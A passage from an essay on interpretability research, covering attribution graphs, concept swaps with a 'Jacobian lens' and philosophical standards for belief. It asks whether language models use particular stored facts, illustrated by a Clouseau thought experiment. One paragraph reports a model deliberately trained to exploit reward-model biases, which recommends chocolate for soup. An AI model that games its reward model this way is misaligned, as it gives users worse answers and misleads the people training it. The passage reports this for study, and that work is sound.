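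In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features both raise the score of "Austin", partly through another group of features that make the model more likely to say "Austin".

### Changing the intermediate state

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by intervening in Claude. First they inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its original value. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capital of some other state. When they inhibited the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features barely changed. When they inhibited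 the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

They then replaced the intermediate state, Texas, with California. In the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

The model had the same weights in both runs, so it must also have stored the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California during the original run, when that fact played no visible part in the answer. One stored fact was therefore active while another was inert, in a network that nobody built to show this contrast, which counts against the shared-activity principle. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how much the two facts share weights. But they report that hidden units in such models typically perform many seemingly unrelated functions, so it would be surprising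 if each of the fifty state capitals had its own units.

Clouseau's case is harder, though, because his two facts support the same conclusion, whereas the capital of California has nothing to do with Dallas. To match his case, a model needs two ways to reach the same answer.

### Several routes to the same answer

Besides the path through Texas, the Dallas graph contains direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features. The model therefore seems to have used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time, as in the version of Clouseau's story where he relies on both facts.

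Some invented numbers show how the swap bears on this. Suppose the score of "Austin" is the sum of three contributions.

| Source | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas features | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "Say a capital" features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dallas features, by the shortcut | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Suppose "Austin" scores 5 and the next-best word scores 1.5. If an experimenter switches off the Texas features, "Austin" still scores 2 and wins, so the removal test makes the Texas features appear to have no effect, although they supplied most of the score. Suppose she instead replaces them with California features of the same strength, which contribute 3 to "Sacramento". The "say a capital" features add 1, so "Sacramento" scores 4 and beats "Austin". Because the answer changes to match the new state, the experiment shows that the route through the state was active, even though the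 shortcut could have produced the original answer without it.

The same substitution works for Alice. If her wish to see her assistant had been a wish to see a friend at the library, she would have gone to the library. If her idle wish to send e-mail had been a wish to post a letter, she would still have gone to the office. Changing the content of each wish gives the right result for both, while removing a wish does not. But the new content might fail to keep the backup idle, or the experimenter might insert it so forcefully that it would have determined the output whichever fact the model had been using. Lindsey and colleagues chose how strongly to activate the new features, and needed to activate them more strongly in some swaps where the replacement was not a US state.

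The substitution also tests only the route through Texas. Inhibiting the Dallas features can't isolate the shortcut, because both routes begin with them. To show that the shortcut contributed, one would have to block the direct connections while leaving the Texas features unchanged.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several mechanisms on almost every prompt they investigated. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path to "basketball" depended on features for Jordan, and another ran from the word "sport" to features that favour naming any sport. Only the first path uses a fact about Jordan, since the second would favour "basketball" at least to some degree even if the question were about a stranger. The model therefore answered partly from its knowledge of Jordan.

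A small contribution can still be decisive. Another of their experiments used a model that other training had given odd habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The training was meant to make the model exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. When they asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The graph traced most of the support for this answer to general features for recipes, and only a weak path came from the features for reward-model biases. Yet inhibiting the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An answer wins by outscoring its rivals, so a minor contributor can tip the balance. The amount a stored item contributed and the difference it made are separate questions, and "Which fact did Clouseau use?" could mean either. (Inhibition also does more than remove a feature,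 because it pushes the activity below zero. The bias features might have made less difference if the researchers had only switched them off.)

### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, so they are a biased sample. They show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps, but not how often it does.

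The graphs also describe a replacement for the model rather than the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence. When the transcoder replaced the feedforward networks, the most probable next token stayed the same in half the cases. Adding error terms makes the outputs match exactly on any one prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms, and matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms. A transcoder feature can write directly to every later layer, so a transcoder could imitate a two-step calculation with single-step connections. Some of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin may therefore come from the transcoder and not from Claude.

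A graph also doesn't explain attention. It records what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", whose acronym the small model completed correctly even though the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affected where the model directed its attention, which the graph treats as fixed. A stored fact could also have its effect mainly through attention, and the graph would then miss most of its influence. A strong contribution is therefore fairly good evidence that an item was active, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it was inert. Clouseau's case requires showing that one item was active and another was inert.

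The main check on a graph is to intervene in the original model, although some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers hold the altered activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of interventions generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. The method has also spread beyond Anthropic, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions of it on the website Neuronpedia.

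### Exchanging one concept at a time

A newer method doesn't depend on a replacement model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in a token's state there alters the states in the final layer, for that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

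$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

$J_\ell$, combined with the matrix that turns final states into token scores, gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction tends to make the model more likely to output "spider", now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

To change a concept, they measure the strength of the activity along two directions, one for the old concept and one for the new, then swap the two values and leave the rest of the state unchanged. The new concept gets exactly the strength the old one had. This avoids much of the worry that the intervention itself forces the answer, because there is little to swap if the old concept was absent.

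They tried this on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When they replaced it with "ant", the most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the answer changed to match the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

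Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap might work because the "spider" direction overlaps with the one for "8", so that it inserts part of the answer. They swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap took effect. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, typically by about 17 per cent, as one would expect if the model used the concept to find the answer.

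They also built a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied it. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in this representation lay along the lens directions, yet swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the lens part from changing in response. A small part of a concept's representation can therefore have most of the effect on a given inference, even when the concept is spread widely through the activity.

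Swapping one concept for another can correctly change a model's answers to several questions. After Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept of France with that of China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when answering three prompts about France. In the full test, which also covered months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked most often for countries and least often for number words. The failures were concentrated where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, so the method may often have missed the state the model was using.

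Another experiment distinguishes between information being present in a model and the model using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks involving a Spanish passage, without naming the language. The lens detected "Spanish" in every task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
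| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | none: the model still wrote fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | none: it still noticed an inserted French sentence |

The results were similar across eight passages. A state that was present every time strongly affected some answers and had no effect on others, which is what common sense requires of a stored belief that a person uses on one occasion and not on another. This result also answers the 1990 claim that it makes no sense to ask which stored fact a network used.

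However, the model must have used some information about the passage's language to continue in Spanish. One representation that the passage was in Spanish was inert, but the model used the same information in another form, which the exchange didn't change. The common-sense story of Clouseau assumes that he has one belief about the train, which either contributed or didn't. A model may hold the same information in several forms, each with its own effects, and then we can't say whether it used the fact without specifying which form we mean.

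These exchanges change single contents, at least approximately, but the directions for related words overlap, which causes crosstalk. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to express. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* presents a small reproduction on an open model.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

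None of the states in these experiments is obviously a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the concepts a system uses from its propositional attitudes. A concept such as "Texas" is neither true nor false, unlike a proposition such as "Austin is the capital of Texas". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, thinking it 80 per cent likely, or supposing it for the sake of argument. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system doesn't alone show whether it represents killing humans or not killing them. If it does represent some disaster, it might be predicting the disaster or aiming at it.

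Lindsey and colleagues' swap replaced one concept with another, but the proposition that Austin is the capital of Texas must lie in whatever leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". The weight $w_{s\to t}$ between two features is a natural candidate for part of it. That weight can persist while the features are inactive, but it contributes to an answer only when they are active. Egan and Chalmers both link standing beliefs to a network's weights and occurrent beliefs to its current activity. Such weights also bear on the 1990 objection that dispositions with shared weights can't make separate contributions, since the graph assigns each connection its own contribution. But Ameisen and colleagues found that interference often makes the lasting weights between features harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt. The weights also belong to the transcoder, which is only one of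 many possible ways to divide up the model's activity.

A connection from "Texas" to "Austin" might also be a mere association between words, as an edited fact may be. The prompts about France give some evidence against this. With the same concept in place, the model gave a capital, a language or a continent depending on the question, so it evidently combined the concept with a relation. Stronger evidence would come from cases where the same concepts can form different propositions. Chalmers describes experiments by Feng and colleagues in which a model read that certain people lived in certain countries. The experimenters used probes, simple programs that decode a model's activity, to recover who lived where from a part of the activity in which a name and its country share values. But these propositions came from the prompt, so the experiments don't show how a model stores such pairings in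 its weights.

Attitudes are the least tested. When the researchers inserted "California" and the model answered "Sacramento", it may have treated Dallas as a Californian city for that one answer, but that isn't enough to count as believing that Dallas is in California. A model asked to imagine Dallas in California would presumably use the same concepts to reach the same answer, so researchers can't use the swap to distinguish believing from supposing. Chalmers points out that current methods mostly deal with states that resemble belief and don't readily extend to goals or probabilities.

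He also describes two kinds of principle philosophers use to decide what a state represents. On information principles, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with in the right conditions. On use principles, it represents whatever it guides later processing and behaviour towards. Many philosophers think a full theory needs both. The Texas features do reasonably well by both standards, because they respond to text about Texas and lead the model to the capital of Texas. The match is imperfect because one of them responds to text about Texan law and government, a part of its meaning that made little difference to the answer.

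Chalmers would accept quite simple states as attitudes in an extended sense. On his view, even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal, whether or not it has a mind. He also thinks that connectionist systems can have propositional attitudes even if they are not built around them, and refers the reader to Ramsey, Stich and Garon for the opposite view. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a more specific standard. They look for an internal mark by which a model distinguishes sentences it treats as true from those it treats as false, and which helps to determine its output. Such a mark is more belief-like the better it meets four requirements:

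- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, the mark is mostly right. Otherwise it couldn't help to explain why the model does well.
- Coherence: the marks are roughly consistent with one another, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
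- Use: the mark guides what the model does.

They hold that no single requirement is enough. In earlier work, they tested probes that had distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences.

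Of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, the swaps come closest to meeting use, since the answers followed the new content in most of the two-step trials. They provide little evidence about accuracy, because "Texas" on its own can't be right or wrong. A single change of country carried over to questions about its capital, language and continent, which is some evidence of coherence, but nobody asked the altered model whether Beijing was not the capital of France. As for uniformity, the same kind of swap worked far more reliably for countries than for number words. Even the successful swaps concern how a model represents a concept, while the requirements are about how it represents truth.

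An experiment closer to Clouseau's case would begin with two stored propositions that each support the same conclusion. The researchers would check that the model answers correctly when they negate or rephrase each one. They would then change the content of one proposition, leaving the other as it was, and see whether the conclusion changed too. To tell belief from supposition, they would repeat the test after asking the model to imagine that one of the propositions was false.
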